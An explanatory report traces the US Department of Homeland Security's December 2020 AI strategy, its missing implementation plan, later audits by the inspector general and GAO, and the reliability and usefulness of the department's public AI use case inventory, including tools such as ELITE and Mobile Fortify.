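# The DHS Artificial Intelligence Strategy of December 2020 and the Task Force That Followed

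## What the December 2020 strategy said

The 16-page *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, dated 3 December 2020, was the first department-wide strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It has five goals: to assess what AI will mean for homeland security, invest in it, limit its risks, build a workforce and improve public trust. DHS created an AI Task Force in 2023 and published an AI Roadmap in 2024. The link between the 2020 strategy and these later steps is less clear than their order suggests.

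Congress created DHS in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, largely from existing agencies. The Department of Homeland Security's *About DHS*, a web page from January 2019, lists more than 240,000 staff and describes DHS as the third-largest Cabinet department. Its operating agencies and offices are called components. The Department of Homeland Security's *Operational and Support Components*, a web page archived in January 2021, was out of date on some offices and still listed the National Protection and Programs Directorate, which had become the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in 2018. But its entries for the main operating agencies were current, and they include Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the Transportation Security Administration, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and Citizenship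 and Immigration Services. DHS also had support offices such as the Science and Technology Directorate, its research arm. One AI policy therefore had to fit a military service, several law enforcement agencies, a disaster relief agency and an office that decides applications for citizenship. The strategy also considered what it called the homeland security enterprise, meaning DHS together with its state, local, tribal, private and foreign partners.

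The strategy defined AI as automated, machine-based technology with some capacity for self-governance, which works toward objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition is broad enough to cover both software that sorts cargo records and software that matches faces. DHS already ran various AI systems in 2020, but according to the strategy, it lacked "a unified, enterprise-level strategic approach" and each component governed its own systems ad hoc.

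### Two executive orders

President Donald Trump signed two executive orders on AI before the strategy appeared, the second on the same day. John Merrill, then a manager in the Science and Technology Directorate, told Federal News Network that the strategy was based on both orders. The strategy itself cites only the second.

President Trump's *Executive Order 13859* of 11 February 2019 launched the American AI Initiative, a program to keep the United States ahead in AI research and deployment. Trump told agencies to invest in AI research, open federal data and computing resources to researchers, lower barriers to the use of AI, shape technical standards, train workers and protect American technology from rival states. Most of this concerns industry and science. One of the order's five principles covers public trust and civil liberties, but the order sets no rules for agencies that want to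 run their own AI systems.

The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) supplied such rules. Its nine principles require an agency's AI to be lawful, purposeful, accurate, secure, understandable, traceable to responsible people, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. The White House summary *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government* presents these as building on principles that the defense and intelligence communities already had. The order gave each agency 30 days to name a responsible official. The council of federal chief information officers had 60 days to settle the format for an inventory of AI uses, after which agencies had 180 days to compile one. Agencies then had another 120 days to plan how to bring every system that departed from the order into line or retire it. The order did not cover national security systems, AI inside common products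 such as word processors, or AI research.

Neither order told departments to write an AI strategy, but DHS wrote one, and so did the Department of Justice (2020) in the same month. The approaching end of Trump's term may have been a factor, though this is an inference. He had lost the November election and had just under seven weeks left in office, so officials who wanted the administration's AI policy on paper had little time. But Nick Reese, who worked on AI policy at DHS, later described the administration as "very active" on AI and its approach as "incremental", according to a summary of his remarks in the University of Maryland School of Public Policy's *GoTech Expert Weighs In*. The sequence fits that description, with an order on research followed by an order on the government's own use and then strategies for single departments.

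### Who wrote it

The Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans led the writing in collaboration with all DHS components. This headquarters office has an advisory role, and its head, an under secretary, is the Secretary's principal policy adviser under the U.S. Code's *Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans*. Two of its officials, Reese and Thomas McDermott, were due to present the work to other federal employees on 31 March 2021 at an event hosted by the government website Digital.gov. According to the event notice, *Artificial Intelligence for Homeland Security* (2021), DHS had spent several months working with federal agencies and the private sector on the goals and objectives. The notice does not name any companies, and neither it nor the strategy records any public consultation on the draft, although DHS promised in the strategy to seek public comment on its future AI systems.

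Reese has since given fuller accounts, which differ slightly on his role in the executive order. In NYU SPS's *Center for Global Affairs Faculty Spotlight* (2023), an interview published by the New York University school where he teaches, he said that he and his team "produced" policies including both the DHS strategy and Executive Order 13960. His faculty biography, NYU SPS's *Nicholas S Reese*, credits him with writing the strategy but describes him only as the lead DHS representative in developing the order. The biography's version is safer, since many people usually work on a White House order. In The Professionals Podcast's *Building Bridges Between Emerging Technologies and Policy* (2024), Reese recalled that work on the order had shown DHS the limits of relying on cybersecurity experts for questions about AI. The department then formed an emerging technology team led by Reese.

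All of this comes from Reese or from institutions that employ or host him. It does explain how the DHS drafters had built a strategy on the order's principles by 3 December, before the order reached the Office of the Federal Register on 7 December and appeared in print on 8 December. They could do that because people at DHS had been helping to write the order.

The two documents still differ in scope. Trump's order takes its definition of AI from a 2018 defense law, while DHS used its own wording, so a DHS component could in principle run a system that counted as AI under one definition but not the other. The order is about how agencies use AI, while the DHS strategy also considers what others might do with it, such as a power company installing an unreliable system or a foreign government attacking an AI system.

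### The five goals

Goal One, to assess AI's impact, is the vaguest. DHS undertook to survey AI research with companies, universities and foreign partners (Objective 1.1), to look through its older systems and procedures for places where AI would help (1.2), and to study how AI could help or harm critical infrastructure (1.3), which includes sectors such as energy, transport, health care and finance. The strategy names specific threats, such as AI-enabled network intrusions, attacks on infrastructure, deepfakes and misinformation campaigns. But none of the three objectives required a report, list or database, so an outsider would have had trouble telling whether DHS had met them.

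The second goal, investment, has a clearer sequence of steps. A group of experts from inside and outside the department would survey its computing power, data storage and security (2.1), and DHS would then write a phased plan for upgrades (2.2). The list of upgrades included high-performance computing, secure cloud services, graphics processors and faster data connections. Each component would estimate its own AI needs and project a budget for them (2.4), covering both the systems and the staff to oversee them. In a single sentence on research, in Objective 2.3, DHS promised to evaluate AI research and invest in whatever might serve its mission. The introduction to the goal is more cautious and leaves open "whether and how" to spend the department's limited research money on AI. It cites unnamed studies that called for a substantial increase in federal spending on AI, but gives no figure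 for what DHS should spend.

Goal Three, to mitigate risk, contains nine of the strategy's 22 objectives and most of its substance. It covers two largely unrelated risks. DHS's own systems might be biased, unreliable or impossible to explain, and hostile states or criminals might use AI against the country. Governance of DHS's systems (Objective 3.5) and defense against adversaries (Objective 3.9) could each have been a separate goal.

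DHS made some fairly exact commitments about its own AI systems. It would set up a process for continually evaluating AI risks, with a report to the Secretary on present and future dangers. Components that ran AI systems would keep checking them for bias and other unintended results (3.1). DHS would also write guidance on when components may use which types of data for AI and how they must protect privacy, and would publish it "to the extent practicable" (3.2). Components would clean up and organize their training datasets to reduce bias (3.3). The data guidance is the easiest of these commitments to check, by seeing whether DHS published it.

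Objective 3.4 required every proposal to use an AI system to include a way for managers, operators and "affected populations" to access the system's training data. Read literally, this meant that a person flagged by a DHS algorithm could ask to see the data it had been trained on. Access was required only where practicable, and the requirement did not apply to certain military, foreign intelligence or law enforcement activities. The strategy did not explain how DHS would reconcile this access with the privacy of the people whose records made up the training data.

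DHS promised an AI Coordination and Advisory Council of internal experts (3.5). It would monitor and support the adoption of AI by components, share good practice, coordinate with other governing bodies in the department, and consider the legal, privacy and civil rights aspects of AI projects. The strategy gave the council no power to approve a system before use or to shut one down afterwards. Trump's order was stricter, calling for mechanisms to deactivate AI whose performance was inconsistent with its intended use. A council that can only advise is a limited remedy for the ad hoc practice in the components that the strategy had just criticized. A defender of the design could answer that components know their own missions, and the strategy does say that they should be free to develop their own requirements.

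The rest of Goal Three deals with parties outside DHS. The department would share information about AI risks with local governments and infrastructure operators and teach them good practice (3.6). It would support common standards at home (3.7) and abroad (3.8), including internationally comparable measures of AI research and deployment. To counter adversaries, it would track their AI capabilities, inform the Secretary and "take effective actions" (3.9). That last objective is only two sentences long, which is little detail for a security department, though DHS may have kept more out of a public document.

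Under Goal Four, DHS would survey its staff to identify employees who already knew about AI. Components without such expertise could borrow these employees to judge a proposed system or to inspect an existing one for technical health and compliance with the strategy (4.1). The council would oversee this work, which is the closest the strategy comes to an inspection regime. Components would find outside training courses and "should" pay for them, with places for managers and oversight staff as well as engineers (4.2). A fellowship program would send DHS employees to companies and universities and bring in outside researchers, and the fellows would report back on new developments (4.3).

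These plans responded to a real shortage of AI experts. Merrill told Federal News Network that competing for them with industry, universities and national laboratories was one of the directorate's biggest challenges, and that it had to partner with the laboratories and universities to make up for its limited resources. Lending out staff ad hoc would help a component with an occasional question, but it would not give the component anyone to do the day-to-day monitoring of a system that Objective 3.1 required.

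Goal Five, public trust, rests on a particular view of the public. The drafters wrote that AI is not widely understood and therefore "carries a negative connotation with many non-experts". On that view distrust is largely a matter of information, and an "educated and supportive American public" would be the result of good communication. Someone who understood face recognition perfectly well and objected to its use at a border would not fit this picture. The objectives are better than the theory, however, because they would give critics something to work with. DHS promised a communications plan (5.1) that would identify seven things:

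1. the intended use of AI;
2. the data an algorithm needs for training and operation;
3. the level of human oversight;
4. how DHS collects, uses, shares and protects information;
5. benchmarks and later audits of performance;
6. the accuracy of results, and redress for people harmed by errors, improper use or disclosure;
7. which decisions people make and which an algorithm makes.

Most of these items make sense only for a particular system, because a department cannot state the training data or accuracy of its AI in general. If DHS meant the list seriously, the "communications plan" would have had to be closer to a public file on each system, with a way for people to complain. The strategy does not spell this out, and the same objective also calls for the plan to deter adversaries, which is a separate purpose.

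Objective 5.2 comes closer to such a file. Future AI systems would "require a public release of system information", and DHS would write a framework for the release and a process for public comment. The promise did not cover systems DHS was already using, whereas Trump's order covered both existing and new uses. The strategy does not mention the inventory that the order required. Under Objective 5.3, DHS would tell the public about AI-related risks when practical.

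All of these promises have exceptions. Under Objective 5.1 they cover certain military, law enforcement and intelligence activities, and under 5.2 certain sensitive military and intelligence systems, with "some exceptions" for law enforcement. Under 5.3, DHS would weigh military, law enforcement and intelligence interests before disclosing a risk. There are good reasons for such secrecy, since a smuggler could exploit knowledge of how a cargo-screening model works. But law enforcement is much of what DHS does, and the strategy's list of work that AI would aid begins with securing the border and identifying and intercepting criminals. The strategy sets no test for when an exception applies and names nobody to decide. Depending on how broadly the exceptions were read, DHS could have opened most of its systems to comment or mainly the harmless ones.

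The published strategy contains several drafting errors. The introduction cites Trump's order as Executive Order 13690, which is a 2015 order on flood risk, though the number is correct elsewhere. The body has 22 objectives, but the contents page lists 21. It omits the objectives on research and continual risk evaluation and lists the one on curating datasets twice. Objective 3.3 refers to data guidance under Objective 2.1, which is the survey of computing power, but the guidance is under 3.2. Objective 1.2 refers to 3.1, which is the data guidance on the contents page but the risk evaluation in the body. The advisory council appears under three slightly different names. Judging from the pattern of mistakes, the most likely explanation is that the drafters added and reordered objectives late and did not update the rest.

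### How DHS meant to enforce it

The strategy gives no budget figures and sets no deadline for any individual objective. Most of its sentences have "DHS" or "DHS Components" as their subject, so readers can seldom tell which official would have to answer for a failure. The Justice Department's strategy of the same month also lacks dates and budget figures, but it makes clear who was responsible for each task. Under each of its four goals, it divides the tasks among department-wide bodies, the office of the chief information officer and the components, and it includes the inventory of AI uses among those tasks.

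DHS left the components' roles, responsibilities, programs and timelines to a separate implementation plan. The strategy and the plan were to guide planning, budgets and training across the department. The Joint Requirements Council, which reviews what DHS components say they need, would use both documents in its reviews. This was potentially the strategy's strongest provision, because it would have tied the strategy to decisions about what components could acquire.

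The Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans, which had led the writing of the strategy, would also assess progress every year and report to the Secretary on successes, obstacles and suggested changes. DHS did not promise to publish these reports or send them to Congress. Because a new president would take office in January 2021, the first report would go to a Secretary who had not issued the strategy. DHS would review whether the strategy needed an update in 2024, the only date the text gives for future action.

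The yearly report and the 2024 review both needed timelines to measure progress against, and the implementation plan was to set them. DHS's inspector general, the department's independent auditor, later found that DHS had not fully carried out the strategy because it had no comprehensive plan for doing so, Seldon reported in *OIG*.

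## The implementation plan that was missing

When President Joe Biden took office in January 2021, his administration inherited the strategy without the implementation plan. The Science and Technology Directorate was the first part of DHS to publicly follow up on the strategy, and apparently the only one to do so in the next two years.

### The research directorate's own plan

In August 2021 the DHS Science and Technology Directorate released its own 18-page plan, the *S&T Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Strategic Plan* (2021). Its three goals were to fund research on new AI for homeland security, help components adopt AI that already worked, and build a workforce trained in the technology. The directorate's researchers would study how to explain a system's outputs, protect privacy, detect bias and defend models against attack. They would also work on how people and AI systems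 can best share tasks, and on AI for securing computer networks.

John Merrill, whose division led the work, said in Nextgov's *DHS Tech Directorate Sets Goals to Guide Risk-Aware Artificial Intelligence Use* that the drafting took about ten months. Staff spent more than two of those months defining AI and machine learning, because they held strong views and the terms had to fit the concepts in the department's strategy. The directorate eventually copied the strategy's definition of AI word for word.

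The drafters also matched their goals to the strategy's, linking their workforce goal to Goal Four, for example, and their research on public trust to Goal Five. This is good evidence that the strategy shaped at least one later document, but the timing limits how much influence it could have had. The directorate's working group first met in the summer of 2020 and held its workshops with DHS staff that October and November, before the strategy came out. The directorate says the group chose its research areas to suit the existing and projected needs of the directorate and the components. The strategy probably supplied the vocabulary and framework but much less of the research agenda.

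The directorate could not have filled the gap left by the missing plan in any case, because its role toward the components is advisory. Merrill told Federal News Network that components could send it information about a system they were investigating and get a technical assessment back. It had no power to make Customs and Border Protection clean up its datasets or to make the Coast Guard survey its staff. It was probably also still waiting for headquarters to set up the advisory council from Objective 3.5. Eight months after the strategy, the directorate's own plan still referred to the required AI governance body in the future tense, promising that the directorate would have a seat on it.

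Like the strategy, the directorate's plan has no deadlines or numerical targets. It leaves the practical details to a further implementation plan, so DHS then had two AI strategies that each promised one. The directorate got further with its own. AFCEA's *Directorate Aids AI Adoption for Homeland Security*, an article that seems to date from early 2022, reports that the directorate had drafted its implementation plan with several DHS components, including the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration. Merrill hoped to release it that month or the next and to use it to justify requests for research money. He had also started a discussion group on AI for DHS staff, and more than 50 people came to the first meeting, though he had expected at most 30.

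Some people inside DHS clearly wanted guidance on AI, but the directorate does not seem to have published its implementation plan. It may have used the draft internally, which could still have influenced budgets, but nobody outside DHS could have measured progress against it.

### A fresh start in 2023

On 27 March 2023 Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas asked the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a panel of outside advisers, for recommendations on the "Development of the Department's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy". One subcommittee would study how DHS could use AI in its missions, and another would study how it could defend against hostile uses of AI. The official notice, DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023), does not mention the AI strategy DHS already had.

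That omission is weak evidence by itself, because "development" can mean developing something further and the notice is short. But in September, DHS (2023) announced a policy on how components may acquire and use AI, based it on Executive Order 13960, and again did not mention its own strategy. By 2023, the people writing AI policy at DHS seem to have been working from the order and relying little, if at all, on the strategy.

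The advisers also wanted a stronger body than the strategy's advisory council. Their subcommittee on missions called for a central AI office with the power to enforce policy, ExecutiveGov reported.

### What the auditors found

The inspector general released the audit on 30 January 2025, ten days after Donald Trump returned to office. According to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*, the auditors set out to assess how far DHS had developed and implemented policies to govern AI. The question had become more pressing because the department's use of AI grew from 2022 to 2023.

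The auditors wrote that DHS "did not effectively execute the strategy" because it had not developed an implementation plan, in a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* reports that DHS failed to implement "some" of the goals and objectives. It adds that the plan would have coordinated AI planning across the department and supported proper reporting on progress. So the auditors found that DHS carried out the strategy incompletely and without coordination.

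The auditors credited DHS with "notable progress" on AI policies, though they judged the set of policies incomplete. The department had issued AI-specific guidance, appointed a Chief AI Officer, created the AI Task Force and several working groups, and set up a process for reporting its uses of AI to the public. It also had rules for face recognition and commercial generative AI tools, and it required staff to complete training and sign rules of behavior before using the generative AI tools.

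The auditors attribute the stalled parts of the strategy to the missing implementation plan, but DHS also had no plan when it took the steps they credit, most of which date from 2023 or later. The lack of a plan therefore cannot be the whole reason the other parts stalled. It may have been partly a symptom. If the department's new leaders had little interest in a strategy written in the last weeks of the previous administration, they would have had little reason to write a plan for it. The press accounts of the audit do not explain why nobody wrote one.

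The auditors' other main criticism was about privacy and civil rights, where they blamed a shortage of resources. DHS's Privacy Office carries out privacy compliance reviews, which check whether a program or technology follows the law and the department's own policies. Biometric Update reported that the office had no formal process for identifying necessary reviews, prioritizing them, or making sure they were finished. An internal check in 2024 found several incomplete reviews, including some on generative AI tools. Nextgov reported that it was also unclear whether AI systems that might affect people's privacy and rights needed such a review.

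The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had drafted but not finalized a framework for assessing the risks of AI to people's rights. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reported that DHS's general framework for managing AI risks was also unfinished. The oversight offices had too few people for the work. An implementation plan was supposed to guide budgets as well as tasks, so it would have been an obvious place to point out this shortage, though it would not have fixed it by itself.

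The auditors made 20 recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them. They asked the Task Force to evaluate and update the strategy, so they still regarded the 2020 document as DHS policy, regardless of how the department's officials viewed it. They also wanted the AI Policy Working Group to write the risk management framework, the Privacy Office to track its reviews, and the civil rights office to finish its framework and have enough resources for continuing oversight.

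It is hard to judge how much the agreement meant. Agencies normally respond to a draft before an audit is published, so the officials who agreed may well have been part of the outgoing administration. Biometric Update doubted at the time that the remedies would become policy under Trump, who had just repealed Biden's guidelines on federal use of AI.

### Which promises DHS kept

Seven of the strategy's promises are concrete enough to check. The audit shows whether DHS kept its promise to produce an implementation plan, but deciding whether it kept several of the others takes some judgment.

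DHS does not seem to have created the advisory council under that name, but almost three years after the strategy it had two groups that covered much of the council's intended work. An August 2023 policy established an AI Policy Working Group, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024). Each component had to send a senior employee with technical expertise, and the group would assess whether components needed to revise their own AI policies. The civil rights office led a Responsible Use Group, which gave guidance on the Task Force's projects and assessed their risks to individual rights.

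The evidence for the risk report is weaker. By October 2024 DHS had produced a report on chemical and biological risks related to AI, according to FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*. Federal agencies had also sent DHS assessments of AI risks in each critical infrastructure sector, according to GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024). These documents cover important parts of the subject, but even together they are not the general outlook that the Secretary was supposed to receive.

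It is less clear whether DHS completed the 2024 review. At the time of the audit, the Task Force was working on updates to the strategy but had not finalized them, so someone had presumably decided that the strategy needed updating. But the auditors still recommended an evaluation, which suggests that nobody had completed one. DHS would have had a reason to work on a strategy even without the review, because an Office of Management and Budget memo required agency AI strategies by March 2025, according to a FedScoop article on the Justice Department.

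| Promise in the 2020 strategy | Status in January 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation plan | Not done | The auditors found that DHS had not developed one |
| Yearly progress report to the Secretary | Unknown | DHS had not promised to publish it |
| AI Coordination and Advisory Council | Done by another route | Two internal groups did similar work from 2023 |
| Public guidance on data for AI | Unknown | The 2023 policy has a rule against discriminatory use of data, which is narrower |
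| Risk report to the Secretary | Done by another route, in part | Later reports covered infrastructure and chemical and biological risks |
| Survey of staff with AI skills | Unknown | No public evidence either way |
| Review of the strategy in 2024 | Unknown | Updates were in progress but unfinished |

"Unknown" means that a promise may or may not have been kept. The yearly reports, for instance, would have been internal documents, so the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans could have written four of them without outsiders knowing. The auditors' complaint about poor reporting on progress makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Still, outsiders cannot tell what became of four of the seven promises, which is a poor result for a public strategy.

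### Why owners and dates matter

The skills survey shows how such a promise can fail without anyone deciding against it. The strategy assigned the survey to "DHS" without naming an office to run it. The department's personnel office, the Science and Technology Directorate or the chief information officer could have run it, or each component could have run its own. Each of them could therefore reasonably leave the job to the others.

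An office that does not regard a task as its own will not request staff or money for it. If an official takes an interest a year later, the budget has no money for the work. The lack of a deadline makes this worse, because the task never becomes overdue. DHS officials also had White House tasks due within days, and a sensible manager does those first. The strategy's yearly progress report was supposed to catch such problems, but there would have been no responsible official to question and no schedule to check the answers against.

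Auditors face the same difficulty, because they compare what an agency did with what it should have done by then. When GAO reviewed a DHS cybersecurity tool, it rated 11 practices on a five-step scale from "fully implemented" to "not implemented", according to the evidence the agency could provide. GAO's AI framework also calls for specific, measurable goals. Most of the strategy's objectives would be hard to rate this way. If DHS had not yet run the skills survey in 2023, an auditor could not have called that a failure, since the department could reply that it still intended to. It was much easier to establish that the implementation plan was missing, which may be why its absence dominates the inspector general's findings on the strategy. The plan had no deadline either, but after four years hardly anyone could argue that it was still coming.

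The Defense Department had the same problem. Its inspector general found in November 2024 that the Pentagon's AI office was overdue with an implementation plan for its own AI strategy. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024) connected the delay to the office's roles and responsibilities.

The risk assessments for critical infrastructure, by contrast, did have owners and a deadline. Each sector had a lead agency, and the assessments were due in January 2024. The agencies submitted them as required, but GAO found that none fully covered the six activities that form the foundation of a risk assessment. The assessments were uneven in quality, but GAO could review them and identify what they lacked.

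According to GAO, DHS still had no plan in December 2023 for bringing its AI systems into line with Executive Order 13960, although the order had set a deadline for one. Adding names and dates to the strategy would therefore not necessarily have led DHS to carry out all of it. But with the order, GAO could point to a specific legal requirement that DHS had missed and to the agency responsible, and DHS agreed to GAO's recommendations.

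A detailed plan from 2021 would have aged badly, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and much of what the auditors examined in generative AI had no counterpart when the strategy came out. But the strategy called for suggested adjustments in every yearly report, and revising an outdated plan each year would have been easier than starting again in 2023 with a new panel of advisers.

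## The public inventory as a test of openness

The strategy's fifth goal was public trust, and the best available test of it is the AI use case inventory, the public list of the department's unclassified, non-sensitive uses of AI. DHS would have had to publish this list even without the strategy. The department's archived web page, *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), cites Executive Order 13960 as the source of the requirement, and FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reports that the requirement later became federal law.

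In Objective 5.2, DHS had also promised to release information about future AI systems, with a process for public comment. It does not appear to have set up such a process. The nearest thing is DHS's November 2021 notice, *Public Perceptions of Emerging Technology* (2021), which invited comments on a planned opinion survey about AI, including face recognition, but did not ask about any particular system. According to Nextgov's *DHS Researching Public Perception of Facial Recognition and AI Use* (2021), a program manager described the survey as part of a larger effort to gauge acceptance of new technology.

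For *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence for Homeland Security* (2024), the research organization RAND surveyed a nationally representative panel on four technologies that DHS uses: face recognition, license plate readers, risk assessment and mobile phone location data. DHS can use such a survey to learn how people feel about face recognition in general, but a traveler cannot use it to object to the system at a particular airport. The inventory therefore remains the main way for the public to learn about individual systems.

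### The entry that was not AI

DHS published its first inventory in 2022, listing 21 of the 79 uses its components had reported. The Chief Technology Officer's staff had collected the reports by sending the components a form with instructions. The staff then removed uses that a component had flagged as sensitive or that were purely research. They also compared the descriptions with the order's definition of AI and spoke to the components' experts.

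For its February 2024 audit, GAO looked closely at the two cybersecurity tools in the inventory. Both belong to a system that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses to share information about cyber threats with companies and foreign partners. One of them, Automated Scoring and Feedback, checks whether other sources support a submitted report and gives it a confidence score. In July 2023, after a series of interviews and document requests, CISA staff told GAO that they had not developed this tool as AI and did not consider it AI.

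The entry had passed review because nobody checked whether the system was AI. The Chief Technology Officer's staff relied on the components to describe their systems accurately, and on the department's ordinary reviews of IT purchases, which cover matters such as contracts, staffing and cybersecurity but not whether a system is AI. When the staff asked for changes to an entry, some components did not reply. CISA's engineers told GAO that they did not understand how to get a system off the list, and they left the matter to two other CISA offices. The entry was still on the list in November 2023.

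The entry may not have been a mistake. The Chief Technology Officer's staff argued that the tool met the order's broad definition of AI, which includes systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight. GAO accepted CISA's view, but the disagreement was a problem whoever was right, because two parts of DHS classified the same tool differently and neither settled the question. GAO concluded that the case "raises questions about the overall reliability" of the inventory. That wording is reasonable, since two entries are too few to estimate how many of the other 19 were wrong.

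Omissions harm the public more than unnecessary entries, which do little harm. The same reliance on components made omissions easy, because a component could keep a use off the list by flagging it as sensitive. The inspector general later found 66 uses on the department's internal inventory that DHS had left out of the public one without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the omitted uses included the face recognition system of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

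DHS disclosed some uses late. When it added facial comparison to the inventory in 2023, Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, called the lack of prompt and complete disclosure "concerning" (EPIC, *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory*, 2023).

### The tool that detects personal information

The other cybersecurity entry, Automated PII Detection, looks for personally identifiable information in reports of cyber threats. It flags possible cases for an analyst, who confirms or rejects each one and removes details not directly related to the threat. GAO rated this tool on 11 practices from its AI framework.

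CISA fully met four of the practices. It had involved the relevant stakeholders, written technical specifications, complied with the relevant laws and guidance, and ensured human supervision, according to Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024). It met five others to varying degrees. Judging from GAO's recommendations, these concerned measurable goals, clear roles, records of how CISA had optimized the tool, performance testing and regular monitoring. CISA had not carried out the last two practices at all, which were documenting where the development data came from and assessing whether it was reliable.

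The gap in the data also limits what human supervision can achieve. Analysts review what the tool flags, so they can correct a false alarm, but they would not necessarily see a name the tool had missed. How often it misses one depends partly on the data behind it. Under the 2020 strategy, components were to clean up their training datasets and plan for access to them. CISA first developed the tool in 2015, but the current version was less than six months old when DHS compiled the 2022 inventory, so CISA had a recent opportunity to document the data.

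GAO made eight recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them. One was for the Chief Technology Officer to verify what components submit to the inventory, and the other seven covered the practices that CISA had not fully met. GAO initially listed all eight as open and said it would update each one after confirming what DHS had done.

Two months earlier, GAO had criticized the inventory in a government-wide audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of the 20 agencies that reported uses of AI. GAO told DHS to add the required information to its inventory. DHS submitted its 2023 inventory as evidence in March 2024, but GAO still found gaps. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025) listed the recommendation as open in July 2025.

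### What the yearly counts measure

The inventory grew from 21 uses in 2022 to 238 in January 2026, but these numbers do not measure the same thing. Most years have two figures, depending on the date or on which entries the source counted.

| Inventory | Uses | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21 | GAO | Published entries, including the disputed one |
| 2023 | 50 | GAO | Published entries as of November 2023 |
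| 2023 | 67 | Just Security | The version that DHS later archived |
| 2024 | 158 | Just Security | Active uses |
| 2024 | 198 | New America | "Known" uses, excluding classified tools |
| January 2026 | 205 | FedScoop | Active uses, added up from three risk categories |
| January 2026 | 238 | Nextgov | All listed uses |

The two figures for 2024 come from Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* and New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. That year's inventory also covered retired systems and systems in development, which probably explains most of the difference. Retired systems may also explain the difference of 33 uses between the two figures for 2026. "Active" is a loose term too, since Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* describes the 200-plus uses in the same inventory as deployed or in development.

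The department's use of AI clearly grew, but the inventory cannot show exactly how fast. Between the 2024 inventory and January 2026, active uses rose by about 30 percent, while total listed uses rose by about 20 percent. Comparing the 158 active uses of 2024 with all 238 uses listed in 2026 would wrongly give 51 percent. The earlier jump from 21 to 67 is even harder to interpret, because DHS was adding both new systems and ones it had previously failed to report.

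The law enforcement figures are also hard to compare across years. By Nextgov's count, 86 of the 238 uses in January 2026 were for law enforcement, including 49 at Customs and Border Protection and 29 at ICE. The 2024 inventory listed 70 uses under "law and justice", seven of them already retired, but it used different topic categories, so the increase may reflect the new categories as much as new systems. The growth at ICE is more certain, because the agency's total, which nearly doubled in a year to 51, does not depend on how uses are sorted by topic.

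### Complete entries that reveal little

According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information. EconoTimes gives no title or number for the review, but it was probably GAO's follow-up to its 2023 recommendation that the inventory include this information. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026), published by the law and policy site Just Security, argued that the public cannot assess the risks and effects of specific systems from the inventory.

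GAO and the critics can both be right, because GAO checked whether the information was there and the critics asked whether it was useful. ICE agents, for example, use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people. The app sends face images, fingerprints and photos of identity documents to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection. DHS's answer on monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights is "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." That completes the field, but DHS gives no results from the monitoring and no error rate for the app. In its 2020 strategy, DHS had promised to tell the public about the accuracy of results and about redress for people harmed by errors. FedScoop reported that when DHS published the January inventory, the app had been in use since May 2025 and ICE had not yet established an appeal process.

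Other agencies' entries are thin too. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* makes the same complaint about the 2025 federal inventories in general, so part of the fault lies with what the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires.

The inventory also relies on agencies to rate their own systems. OMB calls a use high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Such uses need testing, impact assessments, monitoring and a way to appeal. OMB presumes that many law enforcement and biometric uses are high-impact, but agency officials can decide that a particular one is not. Of the 205 active uses in January 2026, DHS rated 51 as high-impact and decided that another 46 were presumed high-impact but did not meet the definition.

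One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir. DHS's stated reason is that the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for significant decisions. Officers are supposed to review each lead before acting on it. But the news site 404 Media reported from internal ICE documents that ELITE can map potential deportation targets, compile dossiers on people and score how likely an address is to be current. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites later reporting and sworn testimony by officers that ICE also uses it to find "target rich" areas.

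DHS has a case under the wording of the rule, because "principal basis" is a demanding standard and an officer makes the final decision. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the appeal to human review a fallacy. Her objection is strong where the tool determines what the officer looks at. If ELITE directs a team to one neighborhood, checking each address later does not undo that choice. An outsider cannot settle the matter from the inventory, because every field in the ELITE entry could be filled in while the description left out the most consequential use.

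ICE used an algorithm called Hurricane Score to estimate how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. It began using the algorithm in February 2019 and retired it in 2026. According to Lawfare, the score took into account how closely ICE was already monitoring a person. Closer supervision therefore raised the score, which could justify still closer supervision. A reader could not notice this from a one-line description of the tool's purpose without also knowing its inputs.

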